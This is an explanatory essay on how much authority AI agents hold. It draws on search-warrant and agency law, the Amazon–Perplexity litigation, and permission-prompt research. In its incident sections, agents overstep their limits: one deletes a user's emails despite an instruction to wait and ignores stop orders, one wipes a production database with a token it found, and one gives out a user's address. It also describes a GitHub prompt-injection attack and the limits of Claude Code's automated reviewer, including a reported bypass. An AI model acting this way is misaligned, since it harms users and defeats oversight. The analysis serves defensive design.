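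The justices disagreed about who should have to clear up an ambiguity. Under the majority's rule, the driver has to think of the limits and state them, while Marshall would have put that burden on the officer. His rule is easy to follow at the roadside, where the driver is standing next to the car. For an AI agent working through hundreds of files, it could mean hundreds of questions. But Marshall also said the officer could instead ask one question at the start, covering both the car and any closed containers.

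An officer owes the driver no loyalty, wants to find evidence, and benefits from a broad interpretation of the consent. A human agent owes the principal loyalty and, under section 2.02, has to interpret an ambiguous instruction with that duty in mind, which gives the principal more protection than *Jimeno* gives a driver. A company building an AI agent for its users has good reason to follow the agency standard.

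In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), the Supreme Court considered implied permission. Two detectives with an unverified tip about marijuana took a trained dog to Joelis Jardines's front porch. After sniffing around, the dog sat at the door to signal drugs, which gave the police grounds for a warrant. The state argued that the dog's sniffing was not a search.

The Court disagreed, five to four. By custom, a visitor may walk up to a front door, knock, wait briefly and leave if nobody answers, and a police officer may do the same. That custom doesn't extend to bringing a drug-sniffing dog. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a license is limited to a particular area and a particular purpose. For example, a driver who lets an officer check the trunk for a body hasn't agreed to a search for narcotics. The dissenters argued that a visitor's license to approach included gathering evidence. Scalia answered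 that nobody is invited onto a porch only to conduct a search.

Purpose determined the scope of consent in both cases. Jimeno's consent extended to the bag because he knew the officer was looking for narcotics, but the purpose for which people let visitors onto a porch didn't cover bringing the dog. An agent sent to find an airline receipt may therefore open an attachment to the airline's message without asking. It shouldn't read a message from the user's doctor, even though the same access token gives it access to both.

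The Court judged the detectives' purpose by what they visibly did, without trying to establish what they were thinking. This approach is convenient for judging AI agents, since a log of the messages an agent opened is better evidence than the model's later explanation.

### Applying agency law to software

The law does not yet recognize AI agents as agents in the legal sense. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, and that person bears the legal consequences even of an unexpected malfunction. A program can't owe a duty or pay damages. Legal scholars have therefore disagreed about how much of agency law is useful for software.

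Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses an example from the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman in which a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. Kolt asks whether the agent may use any platform, whether the instruction has implicit limits, and whether the agent may pass work to other agents, human or artificial. The instruction also leaves unclear how often the agent should report back or seek consent.

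Rewriting the instruction would answer some of these questions and leave others open. Economists have long made the same point about contracts, which are always incomplete because the parties can't foresee everything and would find it too expensive to write down everything they can foresee. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied the idea to AI in 2019. A human employee fills the gaps with common sense and custom, and can be fired. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work less well on AI agents, which operate at great speed and scale and make decisions that people can't interpret. Kolt wants new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents more visible and to settle who is liable.

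In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) think it is a mistake to apply rules for people directly to software. They use agency law to identify harms, then look for engineering that avoids them. Much of that engineering involves application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed sets of requests that a service accepts from other programs. If an airline's API accepts no request to change another passenger's booking, an agent can't change one through it, whatever it infers from its instructions. They consider such limits arguably stronger than the discipline the law imposes on a human agent. In reply to Kolt, they add that software may be easier to monitor than a person.

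But they find that current methods of value alignment, which means training models to follow human values, omit the duties of loyalty and of avoiding conflicts of interest. For example, an agent might favor an airline that pays the agent's developer a commission. The user's instruction to find a flight for under $400 would not prevent that, and few users would think to forbid it.

Desai and Riedl are right that a limit in code is more dependable than the threat of liability, which can't deter software. But the service that writes an API decides how specific its limits are, and Gmail's scopes can't restrict an agent to receipts. Many agents don't use APIs at all. They use websites through a browser, so they can do nearly anything the account holder can. Kolt's questions about implicit limits matter most for these agents.

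### A user's permission on someone else's site

A browser agent is the subject of the leading American case on whether a user's permission is enough when a website's owner objects. Perplexity, an AI startup, released a browser called Comet in 2025. Comet's optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon through the user's account. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next.

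Before the release, Amazon had told the chief executive of Perplexity that the company's AI products could not use Amazon's store. Perplexity still chose not to have Comet announce that an AI agent was active. An announcement would have let Amazon block the agent. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, written for Amazon on 31 October 2025, Kaba (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop using agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's sites. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and its California counterpart.

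On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained.

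Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop, even though users had consented. The Ninth Circuit compared the company to someone who has a friend's key to a safe deposit box but brings a shotgun to the bank. The bank can throw that person out, and the friend's permission doesn't entitle them to return.

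Lawyer Kieran McCarthy called Chesney's ruling "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the statute to AI agents (*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman's blog, 2026).

The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August 2026 in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026), holding that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers at all. The statute punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the court considered the Assistant a tool. Only the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, contacted Amazon's servers. On those facts, the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

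The court also doubted that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an AI tool. Under Amazon's argument, Perplexity would be a trespasser, and its customers might be guilty of helping it. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, so judges resolve real ambiguities in it against liability.

The ruling was narrow. The judges did not decide whether a user's permission can override a site owner's refusal, because they identified the user as the one gaining access, which meant Perplexity did not need Amazon's authorization. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort and whether a different record could show that Perplexity itself "accessed" Amazon. The decision relied partly on where the browser ran, so it may not cover an agent whose browser runs on its developer's servers. The court also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service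 with users.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that site owners are entitled to set terms for "potentially destructive" AI agents and are best placed to guard against the agents' mistakes (MLex, 2026). The court denied the request on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves rely on contract law. Users who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had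 already said that Muse can't see users' passwords or payment methods.

Contract law may suit the dispute better. Users can delegate only the authority they have, and a customer's right to use an Amazon account is subject to Amazon's conditions. If those conditions validly exclude AI agents, telling the agent exactly which book to buy doesn't give it permission to use the account, just as a more precise warrant would not have given Halifax the power to seize Entick's papers. But Amazon sells its own AI agents and would be deciding which competing agents its customers may use. The Ninth Circuit thought an injunction against Perplexity would "impair consumer choice", and a contract term enforced by blocking software can have a similar effect.

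### Whether a warrant is the right comparison

Agency law and consent suggest that a search warrant may be the wrong model for an instruction to an AI agent. The state must justify each item in a warrant because the person being searched hasn't agreed to it, whereas a user delegates willingly and doesn't need a good reason. Applying the warrant standard to every errand would protect users from a decision they are entitled to make.

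This objection is strong when the user understands what the grant includes. It is weaker when someone clicks "allow" on full mailbox access to get one receipt, because agreeing to have the receipt retrieved doesn't mean agreeing to everything the token permits. Marshall's complaint in *Jimeno* was about drivers in a similar position, who consented without foreseeing how others would interpret their consent.

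A user who authorizes an agent also differs from a magistrate who issues a warrant. A magistrate has no stake in the investigation, and the Supreme Court faulted the town justice in *Lo-Ji* for joining one. The user wants the task finished and can save time by granting broad authority. The user has some reason to limit the agent's spending, since the user loses money if it overspends, but this self-interest doesn't protect a colleague whose files are on the same drive.

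Remedies differ too. A court can exclude evidence from an unlawful search, but if an agent deletes a file that has no backup, a finding that it lacked authority won't restore the file. This difference makes a warrant an imperfect comparison, but it is also a reason to take more care over an agent's grant.

Under agency law, a principal who learns of an unauthorized act and knows the important facts can ratify it, and the law then treats it as authorized from the start. If an agent exceeds the user's limit by paying $410 for an excellent flight, the user can still accept the ticket. Officials, by contrast, can't fill in a warrant after the search. Ratification makes a loose grant more tolerable when mistakes are small and the user can choose whether to keep the result, but it doesn't help with an act the user regrets.

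The first reason to compare the magistrate with the user is that both authorize someone who will act out of their sight. The missing list in *Groh* and the catch-all in *Andresen* would cause the same trouble in a grant to an agent, because whoever enforces the grant can't apply a limit that is missing or that readers understand differently. A shop owner can rely on a manager's experience and on their years of working together, but a user may have neither with an agent installed that morning.

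The better argument is that the user's consent doesn't cover other people. A mailbox contains other people's letters, a shared drive contains colleagues' work, and a joint account holds a spouse's money. These people have agreed to nothing, so toward them the agent is more like an officer with a warrant than an invited guest.

The law of consent partly answers whether a person can let an agent read letters that other people wrote to them. In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), the Supreme Court held that someone who shares a home can consent to a search of the shared rooms, because people who live together accept the risk that one of them will let others in. A person who writes to a friend accepts a similar risk that the friend will show the letter to someone else. But in *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), the Court held that one occupant's consent was not enough against another who was at the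 door and refused. The writer of a letter usually has no chance to refuse, because nobody has told them that an agent will read it.

Accepting that a friend may show someone a letter is different from accepting that software may copy it, forward it or act on it. Agency law is the better guide for errands that affect only the user's own property. It lets an agent interpret a short instruction reasonably, but requires express words for the few acts that could do serious damage. When an AI agent can reach other people's data or money, a warrant's requirements of a stated target and a reason fit better, because the user can't waive someone else's protection.

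The user still lacks a neutral magistrate. An employer can supply a partial substitute by having a second person approve any grant that covers colleagues' files, but someone using an agent at home usually has nobody to ask for approval.

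## Incidents in which an agent held more authority than its task needed

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted more than 200 emails from the main inbox of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yue had asked the agent, an open-source program called OpenClaw, to suggest messages to archive or delete. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she also told it "don't action until I tell you to", and that the agent had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox.

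Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which Yue ordered the agent by instant message to stop. It kept going, and she had to run to the computer hosting it. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent stopped only when she killed all its processes there.

Gadget Review's *Meta AI Safety Expert Loses Control of Her Own AI Agent* attributes the incident to context compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long session the agent's software replaces older material with a summary. Yue's real inbox was larger than the test one, and the summary apparently left out the instruction to wait. The agent later told Yue that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. This is weak evidence against the compaction explanation, because a model's account of its own earlier behavior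 is unreliable and Yue's complaint may have supplied the missing instruction.

Testing the agent first was a sensible precaution, and people often decide to trust a new assistant the same way. But the fault appeared only with a large inbox, so a test on a small one couldn't have caught it.

The agent needed only read access to suggest deletions. Gmail and other mail services offer read-only access, and with it the mail server would have refused every deletion, no matter what the summary had left out. Yue could then have reviewed the list and deleted the messages herself. Yan (2026) observes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit. Rewording Yue's instruction would probably not have helped, because it was already clear and narrow.

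### The GitHub token

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example in which the danger comes from outsiders, who played no part in the incident with Yue's agent. The example is based on a vulnerability that the security company Invariant Labs reported in May 2025.

A developer stores code on GitHub, which divides it into repositories, roughly one per project. The developer asks a coding assistant to summarize the open issues in one repository, the bug reports and requests people have posted about it. If the repository is public, strangers can post issues too. One of them plants a prompt injection in an issue, and the assistant responds by reading the developer's private repositories and publishing what it finds. Parkinson and colleagues name no victim, but the attack could expose all the private code the developer can open.

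The summary required two read-only tools on one repository. The developer's "classic" GitHub access token gave the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which could make changes, in every repository the developer could reach. A "fine-grained" GitHub token that allowed the agent only to read that one repository would have stopped the attack.

But the developer's next task might be to fix code that no longer passes its tests, which requires write permission, and the task after that might involve another repository. Creating a new token for each task is tedious, and a token broad enough for a month's work would expose private code every time the agent writes a summary.

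Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent hold little authority by default and borrow more for short periods, within limits its owner has set. In their example, an agent repairing code reads it first to find the fault, then holds write access for only six minutes. They also forbid an agent from combining, within one session, untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change things outside. In a simulated attack, the agent gains temporary access to eight private repositories but can't publish anything from them. The ban continues after that access lapses, because the agent has already read the code.

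A rule about combinations suits this attack, because reading private code did no harm until the agent could also publish it. But the rule would also stop a developer from moving private code into a public project after the agent had read strangers' comments, unless the owner made an exception. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers in their simulation to illustrate the idea and leave open how well it would work in practice.

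### The production database

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jer Crane describes a loss at PocketOS, a small company Crane founded. Car rental firms use its software to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes.

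When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, not knowing it could also delete data. The volume held the production database, the live data that PocketOS's customers relied on. The agent deleted the volume and its backups in nine seconds.

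The most recent backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

Crane complains that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project and environment. He concedes that the process of creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

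A token limited to the staging environment could not have deleted live data. But Crane needed this token to manage web domains, presumably including those of the live service. The project tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, and he doesn't mention any limit on what it can do there, so a token for the live environment might still have allowed the deletion. Crane needed a token that could only change domains.

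Keeping the token where the agent couldn't read it would also have helped. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause to happen, including through credentials it can reach. By that measure, the agent had authority over the whole Railway account before it opened the file, although Crane had never given it the token. In agency law, finding the owner's keys in a drawer doesn't give an assistant authority to use them, but Railway's servers checked only the token.

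When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule from its instructions that prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requested them. Crane treats the deletion as a breach of this rule, but the rule's wording didn't cover it. Git is a program for tracking changes to code, and deleting a volume through Railway is not a git command. Adding "or any other action that can't be undone" would have closed the gap, though the rule would still have worked only if the model followed it. A catch-all clause like this can make a prohibition safer, even though it makes a permission more dangerous.

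Railway has since changed its system to delay every deletion by 48 hours so that users can reverse it. The delay previously applied to deletions made through its website but not to those requested by programs. It protects customers without anyone having to predict which mistake an agent will make.

### The home address

A delay of that kind cannot undo a disclosure. In September 2026, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. Muse agreed to a low price for a keyboard and gave the buyer Robb's home address, Constantin reports in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (2026). The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 p.m. and sent several messages. At 9:27, Muse replied "Yep I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb did not know about the visit. The buyer left at 9:38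 and gave Robb a negative rating.

David Singleton of the Muse team said that in similar cases, Muse turned out to have followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb said that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, reports that Robb later learned he had granted Muse "always allow" permissions when he first connected it to his Marketplace profile, which included his pickup address. He had assumed Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer or giving out the address.

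These accounts are compatible. Muse may have asked properly when Robb connected it, and the setting then didn't require it to ask again. Robb was in much the same position as the driver in *Jimeno*, who could have limited his consent but didn't think to.

A buyer collecting a keyboard needs the address at some point, so a ban on sharing it would have prevented the sale. Robb needed a rule that let Muse answer questions freely but required it to ask him before accepting an offer or telling anyone where he lived. Meta already has such a rule for shopping. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that every purchase needs separate approval, even if the user has connected the store and saved a payment method. Selling deserves similar protection, because having a stranger come to the door can be worse than an unwanted purchase.

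Muse also made a mistake that no setting explains. Robb had set a minimum price for another item, and Muse suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less. Meta acknowledged the error. Software can easily compare a final price with a minimum, but an agent can hint at a discount in many ways, so enforcing the limit when the agent accepts an offer is more practical than checking everything it writes.

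### What a more specific grant can fix

Overreach is an action that goes beyond what the user's task called for. In these cases, it happened because the agent misread its task or lost track of an instruction, an outsider redirected the agent, or the agent's permissions were wider than the owner knew.

| Incident | Cause | Would a clearer instruction have helped? | What narrower access would have helped? |
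|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | Agent apparently lost the instruction | Probably not | Permission to read but not delete |
| GitHub token | Outsider redirected the agent | Not reliably | Permission to read one repository |
| PocketOS database | Agent misjudged the task, and the token was wider than Crane knew | Perhaps | A token for domains only, or one the agent couldn't reach |
| Robb's address | Setting was wider than Robb understood | Perhaps | Approval before accepting an offer or sharing the address |

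A clearer instruction helps most when the agent would otherwise have to guess. If Crane had told the agent to report credential problems and leave them alone, it might have stopped and asked. A clearer instruction helps much less against an outsider who plants text, because that text reaches the model alongside the user's words. Michael and Roesner note that agents unavoidably conflate instructions with data.

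Narrower access helps both when an agent makes things up and when it falls for a prompt injection, because the service refuses any action outside that access, whatever led the agent to attempt it. This may be why designers often treat the two problems together. Of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, ten guard against a well-meaning but fallible agent that might do either.

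Their list of threats does not include an owner's mistaken belief about what a credential permits. Crane thought the token was already narrow, so advice to grant less would have changed nothing. The service that issues a credential has to state plainly what the credential allows, and offer one limited to what the task needs. Even experienced users can find permissions unclear. Grantham-Philips reports that Jason Aten, a technology columnist, found Muse reading notifications of private messages on his Mac. Meta said a user would have to enable two separate permissions for that, and Aten said he had granted neither.

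An agent with narrow access can still do harm within its limits. An agent that may write to only one repository can still ruin the code in it, and Muse had to be able to send messages to sell anything. For such actions, the owner has to rely on the model's judgment, a way to undo mistakes, or approval just before the agent acts.

### How often agents overreach

These incidents can't be used to estimate how often agents overreach. Yue, Crane and Robb all posted about their experiences on social media, but people have little reason to post when an agent files a receipt correctly. Yue's weeks of trouble-free use were reported only because of the incident that followed. Some overreach also goes unnoticed, such as when an agent reads a message it didn't need.

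Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. This suggests that agents won't reliably limit themselves when they have more authority than they need. But choosing an overly powerful tool often does no damage, and test scenarios may not resemble ordinary use.

Other figures they cite measure how much authority goes unused. In one company's analysis of cloud computing accounts, people and programs used only 1% of the permissions they held. Another study found excessive permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. Excess authority is common and usually goes unused, so counting overbroad grants would greatly overstate the number of harmful incidents. Calculating the true rate of such incidents requires data on ordinary sessions, and Anthropic has published some on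 harm that users did not request.

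## Asking a person to approve every action

Phone makers asked users to grant permissions years before AI agents existed. Until 2015, Android, Google's phone operating system, showed users a list of each app's permissions when they installed it. The list might include reading the user's contacts or sending text messages, and the user had to accept all of it or cancel the installation.

Few people read these lists. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to permissions during an installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed, and 42% of the laboratory participants didn't know that permissions existed. But a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe in detail a time they had cancelled an installation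 because of permissions. Felt and colleagues thought this careful minority might protect other users by writing reviews. That could work for an app that millions of people install, but nobody else will have reviewed the particular command an agent is about to run.

With Android 6.0, Google moved permission requests to the moment of use, as Lake (2015) explained in *Building better apps with Runtime Permissions*. A navigation app, for example, could ask for the user's location when the user first wanted directions. People used this context when deciding. In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) followed 157 people for six weeks. Participants accepted 84% of requests overall, refusing 23% of those for the microphone but only 10% of those for the calendar. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations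 and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021), which covered 1,719 people, found that users were more than twice as likely to refuse a request they hadn't expected.

Better timing didn't make the permissions much easier to understand. In *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (2021), Shen, Wei and colleagues found that only 6.1% of users could accurately infer from the phone's wording what a group of permissions covered. A phone also generally shows one prompt for each app and permission, whereas an agent that needs approval for every action may show hundreds in a session.

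### Claude Code's permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do nearly anything the user can do on the computer. At first, it asked for approval by default before most edits and commands. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. It also described approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests accumulate. By August, users were accepting 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

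A high approval rate is weak evidence that a reviewer isn't paying attention. If 97% of the requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which can't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

The rules people write to avoid the prompts are better evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as one allowing any command that starts with "python". That rule lets the agent run any Python program it writes, including one that deletes files or sends them somewhere. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules, so either about half or about a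 quarter of active users had given the agent almost unlimited use of the shell.

62% of users had at some point turned off the prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. Per-action approval, the narrowest permission a user can give an agent, leads many people to give one of the broadest.

Small studies suggest why. Of the 16 people questioned for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that products shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver.

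Some prompts don't give even an attentive reader enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the user is approving whatever that script contains.

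### Approving a plan

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. In plan mode, the agent explores the project and lists the changes it would make, but normally can't edit the source code until the user agrees. The user can approve the plan, edit it or tell the agent to keep planning.

The gap suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't show that they catch 13 times as much danger in them. Someone may reject a plan because it is clumsy or solves the wrong problem, and sending it back disrupts little because the agent hasn't changed anything yet. A plan describes the work in terms of what the user wants, so the user is well placed to judge it. A single command is often one obscure step among dozens, and refusing it holds up the whole task.

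However, a plan can include only what the agent expects to do. The agent at PocketOS is unlikely to have listed deleting a database in a plan written an hour earlier. Approving a plan settles the purpose of the work and its main steps, but a step that nobody foresaw still needs either another question to the user or an automated check.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's alternative to approval prompts is auto mode, in which a second model decides whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic compared auto mode with people before making it the default for most subscribers in August 2026.

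It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

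The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people refused six that the reviewer allowed. By subtraction, the person and the reviewer both rejected 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
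| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the person and the reviewer both had to approve every command, they would have stopped 943, raising the catch rate from 89.0% for the reviewer alone to only 89.6%. The person adds so little partly because people refused only about 5% of the commands that the reviewer missed, compared with 14.6% of those it caught. Presumably some commands were harder for both to recognize.

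People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to see it late.

But fatigue explains only part of the failure. Even early in a session, people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Asking less often would not be enough if the requests were still as hard to understand, or if people still had as little reason to care about them.

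The testers did have little reason to care, since they had nothing of their own to lose and could reasonably assume that a dangerous command wouldn't do real damage in a test environment. A developer whose own files are at risk would probably be more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which is what the reviewer is built to detect. And Anthropic ran the study on its own product, which it has a commercial reason to promote. It reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code).

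These are good reasons to doubt that real users catch exactly 13.6% of dangerous commands, but weaker reasons to doubt that the reviewer did better. To match the reviewer, real users would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers did.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model then gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database, for example, would score 7 for severity.

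Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These users were doing real work with something at stake, which answers one objection to the experiment. But nobody assigned them to a mode at random. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes work themselves, so the manual sessions may have included more work on live systems, where a mistake is more serious. There could also be a bias in the other direction, because people leave auto mode running on long tasks, which gives the agent more chances to do harm in one session.

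The figures also can't show how often agents cause serious harm in general, because they are shares of flagged sessions and Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions its systems never flagged.

### How the automated reviewer decides

Claude Code first applies any rules the user has written, but auto mode suspends very broad ones, such as those allowing every Python command. Reading files and editing files inside the project normally go ahead without review, because a developer can later inspect and undo those edits. Most other actions go to the reviewer.

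The reviewer Anthropic described in March works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, gives a yes-or-no answer. The model reasons about an action at length only if the filter flags it. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage reduced that to 0.4%. This error rate matters for interpreting the experiment, because a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command.

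The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files it has read. The agent therefore can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and an attacker can't plant instructions that reach the reviewer directly. But when the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

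Much of the reviewer's work is deciding whether the user authorized a particular action. A force-push, for example, overwrites a project's shared history and can erase other people's work. Under Anthropic's rules, asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize one, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. Telling it "you can force-push" isn't enough, because that doesn't identify the branch. An approval normally covers one action unless the user says it should last.

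Anthropic's rule is stricter than agency law's usual test for implied authority, and closer to the Uniform Power of Attorney Act's list of powers that must be granted expressly.

Some actions stay blocked no matter how clearly the user asks. The built-in example is data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets somewhere they don't belong. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organizations can add their own prohibitions.

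When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to continue. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. This is a better use of a person than constant prompting, because the questions are rare and come when something unusual is happening.

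The reviewer also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". But it finds them by rereading the conversation each time, so a limit can be lost if context compaction removes the message that stated it, as apparently happened to Summer Yue's instruction to wait. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule to users who need a firm guarantee.

### What the reviewer misses

In March, Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real actions in which its own employees' agents had gone too far. It missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, it treated a user's instruction to "Clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission for a force-push.

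Auto mode did much worse in an outside test of vague instructions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests and examined 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of these were edits to project files, which never reach the reviewer.

That result is compatible with the 89% catch rate because the two tests measured different abilities. The commands in Anthropic's experiment were obviously dangerous. In the outside test, whether an action was acceptable depended on what the user had meant, which was unclear from the requests. An automated reviewer can compensate for a user's inattention, but it can't supply a decision the user never made. Specific instructions therefore still matter when software reviews the actions, because they give it something to check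 the actions against.

It also means the experiment with the paid testers left out a person's main advantage, because the testers had no private knowledge of what a request meant. A user knows, for example, whether "old branches" meant the copies on a laptop or the ones the whole team shares.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that constant approval prompts don't keep anyone safe, but he objects in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries most about prompt injection and wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about it.

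Those claims rest on tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The company made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even without the reviewer or approval prompts, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. Nearly all the protection came from the models' own resistance, so the test reveals little about how much the reviewer adds. Later in August, a security researcher got past auto mode in most of a small number of trials, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

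Willison gives the example of a malicious software package whose instructions look like an ordinary step in running a project's tests. Neither a person nor a model can easily recognize such a step as dangerous. He would rather run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm.

His objection to the remaining 11% only weakly supports manual approval, since the testers missed far more. It better supports narrower access, which doesn't depend on anyone recognizing an attack.

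### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar system for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the internet. When Codex needs to do something outside those limits, a separate agent decides whether to allow it.

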